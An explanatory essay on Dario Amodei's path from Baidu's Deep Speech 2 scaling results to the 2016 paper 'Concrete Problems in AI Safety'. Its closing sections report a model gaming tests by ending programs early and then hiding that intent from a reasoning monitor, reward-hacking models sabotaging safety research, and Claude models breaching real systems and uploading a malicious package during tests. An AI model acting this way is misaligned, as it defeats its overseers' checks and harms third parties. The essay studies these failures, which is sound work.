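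For Mandarin, the team changed little except the output, which became a choice among about 6,000 characters. The system didn't need to model the language's tones explicitly, as older systems often did. On 100 short voice queries, it got 3.7 per cent of characters wrong, while a group of five people working together got 4.0 per cent wrong. That difference is small, only three characters in total if the queries averaged ten characters each. The gap was wider on a set of 250 queries, where the system got 5.7 per cent wrong and a single person got 9.7 per cent wrong.

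The research model could not transcribe live speech because its backward-running units need the end of a recording before they can start. The team built a forward-only version for Baidu's servers that uses only a few steps of upcoming audio. Its character error rate on Mandarin was 6.10 per cent, compared with 5.81 per cent for the research model.

### What more data and larger models achieved

The experiment that mattered most for Amodei's later career takes up less than a page of the paper. The team trained the same 68-million-parameter network on random fractions of the English data and measured its errors on two development sets, recordings researchers use for tuning rather than final tests. The last column of the table below is calculated from the second.

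| Hours of speech | Error, regular recordings (%) | Error, noisy recordings (%) | Average cut in regular error per doubling of data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23 | 50.97 | – |
| 1,200 | 13.80 | 22.99 | 20 |
| 2,400 | 11.65 | 20.41 | 16 |
| 6,000 | 9.51 | 15.90 | 14 |
| 12,000 | 8.46 | 13.59 | 11 |

Amodei and colleagues described the relation between error and hours of data as a power law, meaning that multiplying the hours by a given factor always multiplies the error by another fixed factor. The formula is error = a × hours^(−b), where a and b are constants. They found that error fell by about 40 per cent for each tenfold increase in data, which corresponds to b = 0.22.

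That describes the second tenfold step well, since going from 1,200 to 12,000 hours cut the error on regular recordings by 39 per cent. But the first step, from 120 to 1,200 hours, cut it by 53 per cent. If that rate had continued, the error at 12,000 hours would have been 6.5 per cent instead of 8.46. No single exponent fits the whole range, and on regular recordings each doubling of the data reduced the error by less than the one before. The error on noisy recordings also fell fastest at first, but after that the gains went up and down with no clear trend.

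One likely reason is that the network stayed the same size, which limits how much it can learn from more data. Two years later, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), a paper by Baidu researchers, reported that a smaller version of Deep Speech 2 with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of speech, and one with 6 million at around 860. If the limit rises roughly in proportion to size, a 68-million-parameter network would reach it between 7,000 and 10,000 hours. This is a crude extrapolation from a slightly different design, and the network in the table was still improving at 12,000 hours, but it suggests that size could have been limiting the network's performance by then.

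The 2015 team also varied the network's size while keeping the data fixed. Some of these networks used gated recurrent units, a more complex design that controls what each unit keeps from earlier steps.

| Parameters (millions) | Type of recurrent layer | Error, regular recordings (%) | Error, noisy recordings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | gated | 10.59 | 21.38 |
| 38 | gated | 9.06 | 17.07 |
| 70 | gated | 8.54 | 15.98 |
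| 70 | simple | 8.44 | 15.09 |
| 100 | gated | 7.78 | 14.17 |
| 100 | simple | 7.73 | 13.06 |

Larger networks did better every time. The gated design clearly outperformed the simple one in small networks, but by 70 million parameters the simple one did better, helped by two extra convolutional layers. The gains from size were uneven. Going from 38 to 70 million parameters cut the regular error of the gated networks by 6 per cent, while the smaller increase from 70 to 100 million cut it by 9 per cent.

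### From speech to scaling laws

Amodei told Big Technology that the Baidu results had a big impact on him "because I saw these very smooth trends". On the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*), he recalled that people in the field were always saying they lacked the algorithms they needed. The speech results suggested that models could instead be improved by scaling, which means adding data, parameters and computing power without a new method.

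The published tables cover only five amounts of data and four sizes of network, all on one task, so "very smooth" is a generous description of the results. They gave good reason to suspect that scaling would keep working on speech, but they could not show that it would work on anything else.

Hestness and colleagues supplied much of the missing evidence. Two of them, Sharan Narang and Greg Diamos, had worked on Deep Speech 2; Amodei had left by then and was not an author. They used about 50 years of graphics-processor time to test translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech, using larger networks as the data increased. In all four, error followed a power law over a wide range of data sizes. For speech, using the same 11,940 hours and measuring character errors without a language model, they found an exponent of 0.299, so ten times the data halves the error. Word prediction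 improved much more slowly, with an exponent of about 0.066, so ten times the data reduced the loss by only 14 per cent. Better network designs reduced the error but did not increase the exponent.

OpenAI took the idea further with networks that predict text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues tested models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, whereas the largest network in Baidu's size table was less than six times bigger than the smallest. The loss followed a power law in parameters, in data and in computing power, as long as neither of the other two was in short supply. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. When the researchers increased only the data or only the network's size, the returns diminished, as they had in Baidu's data experiment. They calculated that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much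 data to avoid this.

Amodei is the last of that paper's ten authors, and according to its statement of contributions, he "provided guidance throughout the project" while Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research. His accounts of when he became convinced differ in emphasis. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he dated the insight to 2019 and 2020, when he and a group at OpenAI were among the first to recognise it. When the venture capital firm a16z asked what had given him confidence that scaling would hold, he named GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. These accounts are consistent with his memories of Baidu if his work on speech gave him the idea and language models persuaded him that it applied more generally.

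### Credit, and the rivalry inside Baidu

Deep Speech 2 lists its 34 authors alphabetically, according to a footnote, so the usual citation, "Amodei et al.", doesn't indicate who led the work. In *百度最狠前员工* ("Baidu's most ruthless former employee", 2026), the Chinese business site Huxiu traces the scaling laws to an intuition Amodei had at the lab. He may well have taken the trend more seriously than most of his colleagues, but he wasn't alone. Diamos told Big Technology it was the most significant discovery he had seen in his life.

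Amodei is not an author of the first Deep Speech paper, which came out in December 2014, about a month after he arrived. Cheng Yanjing, a writer for the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, nevertheless puts him on the team that built the system, in *Anthropic创始人，到底在“百度”经历了什么？* (2026) ("What did Anthropic's founder actually go through at Baidu?"). Of the four team members the article names, only Ng is among the paper's 11 authors. Amodei could hardly have done more than help in his first weeks.

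Cheng mainly describes a contest between Ng's lab and a second speech team, led by Jia Lei, in Baidu's search division in Beijing. The lab had the more advanced design, but Jia's team had solid engineering and recordings of real users, which the lab struggled to get. Jia's team narrowly won an internal test. According to a rumour Cheng repeats, Ng then complained to senior management that something was wrong with the data from Jia's team. The search division's speech team ended up reporting to Ng, Jia left to co-found a company, and Amodei went to Google.

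Big Technology also describes turf battles over control of the lab's technology, know-how and resources, but its account of the outcome differs. It reports that interference from powerful figures in China set off an exodus, and that Amodei left as the lab fell apart. Ng declined to comment.

Both accounts describe a struggle but differ on who came out ahead. Cheng's calls for caution because it relies heavily on unnamed insiders and contains a mistake about the first Deep Speech team. Other evidence does support Cheng's timing, in which Ng left in March 2017 and Baidu folded the lab into its self-driving and other departments a few months later. In August 2017, a podcast from the start-up investor Y Combinator (2017) still introduced Coates as the lab's director. Amodei had left in October 2015, two months before the Deep Speech 2 paper appeared, so even if the lab was already falling apart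 then, it lasted nearly two more years.

The lab's measurements help explain why data was worth fighting over, since each doubling of the hours of speech had reduced errors. Relations with Baidu's other speech researchers can't have been entirely hostile, because Deep Speech 2 thanks the company's speech technology group for help in preparing data. Cheng reports that former members of Jia's team later praised the lab's end-to-end design, while former members of Ng's team praised the search team's skill at cleaning data. The lab won control, but by Cheng's account Deep Speech never replaced Baidu's existing speech system on a large scale.

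## Google Brain and the paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

While Baidu's lab was losing people, Elon Musk invited Amodei and several other AI researchers to dinner at the Rosewood hotel in Menlo Park, California. Musk feared that Google would come to control AI, according to Big Technology, and he decided to fund a competitor. The guests included Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who went on to found OpenAI with Musk. Amodei considered joining them but had doubts about such a new organisation, and in October 2015 he went to Google Brain instead.

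Big Technology attributes his departure about ten months later to "large-company morass". Amodei gave a different reason in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours (Wiblin, 2017), saying that OpenAI had very talented researchers and was a good place to think about safety alongside ongoing research. Both reasons may be true, but there is little sign that Google obstructed his work on safety. Google promoted his paper on its research blog, and he and his co-authors thanked the Google Brain team in the paper for encouraging them to publish. He moved to OpenAI about a month after the paper came out.

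### When he began to worry about AI

Big Technology says Amodei became interested in safety at Google, but other evidence suggests an earlier date. A November 2026 *New York Times* profile, "The Making of Anthropic's C.E.O.", was based on interviews with people who had known him, though Amodei declined to take part. The Chinese news site Ifeng summarises the profile in *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026) ("The surreal life so far of Claude's founder"). A school friend, Colin Heckman, remembered Amodei enthusing one evening in 2007 about *The Singularity Is Near*, in which Ray Kurzweil predicts that machines will overtake human intelligence. Amodei thought this might happen before 2040. He also began to read blogs such as *Overcoming Bias* and came across Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Ifeng adds that by about 2015 Amodei was warning colleagues at Baidu that AI might soon match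 the human brain and that its developers could lose control of it.

Some of these memories are almost 20 years old, and enthusiasm for Kurzweil does not imply fear of AI. But Amodei confirmed part of the story in an August 2016 interview for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology (Conn (2016), *Transcript*). He said he had known for some time about the work of Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. He found it thought-provoking but wanted to study how existing systems go wrong.

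He traced that interest to the trouble speech recognisers had with accents and noise, which gave him the impression that neural networks were brittle. That impression grew stronger after Google Photos labelled Black people as gorillas. Amodei later told Wiblin that this happened while he was at Google, but it happened in the summer of 2015, a few months before he arrived.

Most likely, Amodei read about extreme risks years before he worked on AI, then saw failures he could measure at Baidu, where the gains from scaling also suggested rapid progress, and turned his concern into research at Google.

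### What counts as an accident

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) reviews earlier research and proposes new experiments but reports none. Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford, Paul Christiano at Berkeley and John Schulman at OpenAI. A note marks Amodei and Olah as equal contributors. Some of the ideas predate the paper, and the section on oversight draws heavily on an essay by Christiano.

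The paper is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of an AI system. Deliberate misuse, such as a criminal using AI to break into a bank, does not count. Much of the discussion concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward and learns which actions earn more of it. The rule that assigns the reward is one kind of objective function, the formula a designer uses to score success.

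Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by what went wrong. In side effects and reward hacking, the designer has written down the wrong objective, so even a perfect learner would do harm. In scalable oversight, the designer has a way to judge success, but it is impractical to use often. A system with the right objective can still do damage while it explores, or because its training data did not prepare it for the conditions it meets. The paper illustrates all five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

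### Side effects

If a robot earns points only for cleaning, it has no reason to avoid a vase in its way. The designer could subtract points for broken vases, but an office contains many other things the robot could damage. Amodei and colleagues suggest a general penalty for changing the environment.

An invented example shows how hard it is to set such a penalty. A fast route earns the robot 5 points but breaks a vase, and a careful route earns 3. Removing the mess and breaking the vase each count as one unit of change, and the designer subtracts λ points per unit.

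| λ | Fast route (5 − 2λ) | Careful route (3 − λ) | Doing nothing | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Breaks the vase |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Cleans carefully |
| 4 | −3 | −1 | 0 | Nothing |

The robot cleans carefully only if λ is between 2 and 3. Below 2 it scores higher by breaking the vase, and above 3 it scores higher by standing still, because the penalty also applies to the change the owner wants. If the careful route earned only 2 points, no value of λ would work, because it would have to be above 3 to protect the vase and below 2 to make cleaning worthwhile.

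The designer could count the broken vase as three units, which makes the fast route worth 5 − 4λ. Any λ between about 0.67 and 3 would then work. But the designer would have to decide how much a vase matters compared with a mess, and the purpose of the general penalty was to avoid making such decisions for every object.

The robot also needs a baseline for measuring change. If the baseline is the room as it was at the start, the robot has a reason to stop others from moving things. The designer could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may drop it. Amodei and colleagues also consider limiting the robot's influence over its surroundings. One standard measure of influence counts the outcomes an agent can choose between, so a single button that cuts the power to a million homes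 scores very low. Penalising influence could also lead the robot to smash the vase now to remove the option of smashing it later.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested that a system might instead learn the penalty for side effects from many tasks, since painting robots and cleaning robots should both avoid knocking over furniture. As a first test, it proposed a simple simulated room with obstacles in a different place each time. A system that had learned to avoid damage in general should not need a warning about each object.

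### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans can make more messes. If the designer notices that the robot uses more bleach on days when it cleans well, and starts rewarding bleach use, the robot can pour bleach down the drain. Bleach use was a fair guide to cleanliness only until it was rewarded, an instance of what economists call Goodhart's law.

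"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites a real case of a system meeting its goal in an unintended way. An evolutionary program that was supposed to design a circuit to keep time produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. Amodei later described a better-known case to Wiblin. He had trained a system to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The boat found a lagoon full of targets and circled there without finishing the race.

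Amodei and colleagues list ten possible defences. The most ambitious is to make the reward function a learning system too, and have it search for behaviour that scores well but that people would reject. It would have to be more capable, in some sense, than the system it was checking. A simpler idea is to combine several measures of success, which helps unless the same trick works on all of them. The designer could also leave a deliberate loophole as a "trip wire" and stop the system if it exploits the flaw. The authors warn that a sufficiently capable system might recognise the trap and cheat somewhere else.

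### Oversight, exploration and unfamiliar conditions

The robot should throw away sweet wrappers but keep a phone that someone has dropped. Asking everyone in the office about every object would make it too impractical to sell. Amodei told Conn's listeners that even a concert ticket that is valuable the day before the concert is rubbish the day after. The main proposal for scalable oversight is to show the system its true reward on only a small share of its attempts and have it learn to predict the rest. If the true reward comes from a thorough inspection, the robot might learn to predict the result from the dirt it can see. Sweeping dirt under the rug would not earn a reward, provided the inspector looks there. A first experiment would give the reward on a random 10 per cent of attempts at a simple task, such as balancing a pole, and test whether the system learned almost as fast as usual.

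Christiano, Amodei and four others at OpenAI and DeepMind continued this line of work in 2017 with "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences". In their method, a person watches two short clips of a system's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network learns to predict these choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. OpenAI later used human feedback to fine-tune GPT-2, according to Big Technology. The method is still vulnerable to reward hacking because a system can exploit mistakes in the learned reward, a risk described in the 2016 paper.

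Safe exploration concerns the actions a system takes to learn. The cleaning robot should try different ways of mopping, but it shouldn't put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Many learning methods explore by acting at random or by assuming the best about untried actions, without accounting for danger. Engineers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too low, but they can't foresee every way a system could crash a power grid. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests that systems practise in simulation, learn from human demonstrations or explore only where they can recover from a mistake. For example, a drone can experiment freely high above the ground because someone has time to take over.

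Distributional shift occurs when a system is used in conditions that differ from those it was trained in. Cleaning methods the robot learned on a factory floor might ruin an office, and it might try to wash an office pet with soap. A system's confidence in such mistakes is more dangerous than the mistakes themselves. Amodei and colleagues therefore want a system to estimate how well it is doing in new conditions, even without being given the right answers.

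One method they discuss gives more weight to the training examples that resemble the new conditions. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a speech recogniser gets 5 per cent of words wrong for unaccented speakers and 25 per cent for accented ones, who make up 10 per cent of its test recordings but half of its users. The test gives an average error of

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 25 = 7 per cent

although users will experience 15 per cent. Counting each accented recording 5 times (0.5 / 0.1) and each of the others 0.56 times (0.5 / 0.9) gives the correct 15. But if only one recording in a thousand were accented, each would count 500 times and the estimate would depend on a handful of speakers. With none at all, the method fails. It also assumes that the same sounds stand for the same words in both groups, and nobody can check that without transcripts from the new one.

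Another approach is to train on varied data. The paper notes that one of its authors had found this to work in speech recognition and cites Deep Speech 2, so that author must be Amodei. The paper also proposes training a recogniser on standard speech and testing whether its confidence still matches its accuracy on noisy and accented speech, an experiment close to his earlier work. When a system detects that its predictions may be unreliable, it could ask a person for help, move closer to the speaker or choose a more cautious action.

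### Why the problems had to be testable

Most public discussion of AI accidents had been about machines far more intelligent than people. Amodei and colleagues thought this led to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". Amodei told Conn's listeners that he didn't rule out such scenarios and was glad that some people were thinking about them. He disagreed with those people about tactics, because he wanted problems on which researchers could try an idea, see which part failed and try again.

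He also hoped that researchers would not have to choose between working on present and future risks. He told Wiblin that a mislabelled photograph and a powerful system that moves from simulation to the real world are both cases of distributional shift, and that researchers could update their methods as systems improved. A blogger who spoke to him that summer reports in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017) that he thought the most valuable safety research would also help solve current problems.

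The approach suited machine-learning researchers, many of whom distrusted talk of superintelligence. Andrew Ng, who had hired Amodei at Baidu, compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Amodei said these researchers received the paper very well. He cited Oren Etzioni, a prominent sceptic of long-term AI risk, who had told a reporter, "These are the right people asking the right questions."

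Amodei admitted that the research might prove irrelevant to much more powerful systems. He told Wiblin that in that case he would still have done some useful machine learning, and the safety work would have to be done later. Taking that risk is reasonable only if the problems the research neglects can safely be left until then.

### What the critics say is missing

Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the organisation Yudkowsky co-founded, doubted that they could. Amodei told Wiblin that some of them saw the destruction of humanity as the default outcome of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do whatever human minds can. Trial and error is little use against a failure that nobody survives, or against a system that can hide its faults during testing. Amodei disagreed that catastrophe was likely, and thought there was perhaps a better than even chance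 that the way to make AGI safe would become clear as it approached. But he accepted that very powerful systems would almost certainly have problems of their own, which he doubted anyone could identify yet.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions in passing that a system might have an incentive to coerce the people who control its reward, and it cites work on keeping a system from blocking its own shutdown. It proposes no experiment on either. The authors argue that their five problems will matter more as AI advances, and that the risk of larger accidents is hard to gauge but worth preparing for.

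Raji and Dobbe (2024) thought the paper too narrow in a different way. Their *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* applied its categories to real failures, including the death of a woman hit by an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The operator was looking at a phone, and managers rarely checked on operators' behaviour, though they could have. US investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". The crash also resembles the paper's category of unsafe exploration, since Uber was using public roads to collect data and improve its software. Raji and Dobbe also object that the paper takes the designer's good intentions for granted. A company may know that its product harms people and sell it anyway, and those people seldom have a say in the design.

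Amodei and colleagues had anticipated part of this, listing privacy, fairness, security, deliberate abuse and economic policy as separate problems and urging others to work on them. This fairly answers the complaint that they left out misuse, but it does not deal with the Uber crash, which was an accident by their own definition. The paper has a good deal to offer on better algorithms but almost nothing on how managers should supervise operators, and either might have prevented the crash.

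### The problems in later systems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* predicted that reward hacking would become more common as systems grew more complex, and it has become a routine problem in training language models. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that, while learning to program, discovered it could pass by ending the program before all the tests had run. A second model caught much of this cheating by reading the first one's written reasoning. But when the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to keep cheating without writing the intention down. The 2016 paper had warned of much the same danger in its discussion of trip wires.

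Anthropic found a consequence of reward hacking that Amodei and his colleagues had not foreseen in the 2016 paper. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), its researchers taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where those cheats worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave elsewhere, and even tried to sabotage AI safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting largely prevented this other misbehavior. Amodei and his colleagues had treated a hack mainly as a fault in one objective, which the designer might repair. The 2025 results suggest that learning to hack can also change how a model behaves on tasks where the objective was sound.

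In 2017, Amodei imagined a system that leaves its simulation and does damage in the real world, and distributional shift has since produced a similar case. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

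The 2016 paper concentrates on systems that fail to notice that conditions have changed. Anthropic found that its models had evidence that their surroundings were real, but discounted it and pursued their tasks recklessly. The models needed to give that evidence more weight than the task, so a better detector of unfamiliar conditions would not have been enough. The incidents also support Raji and Dobbe, since it was people who connected the models to the internet and told them that nothing there was real.
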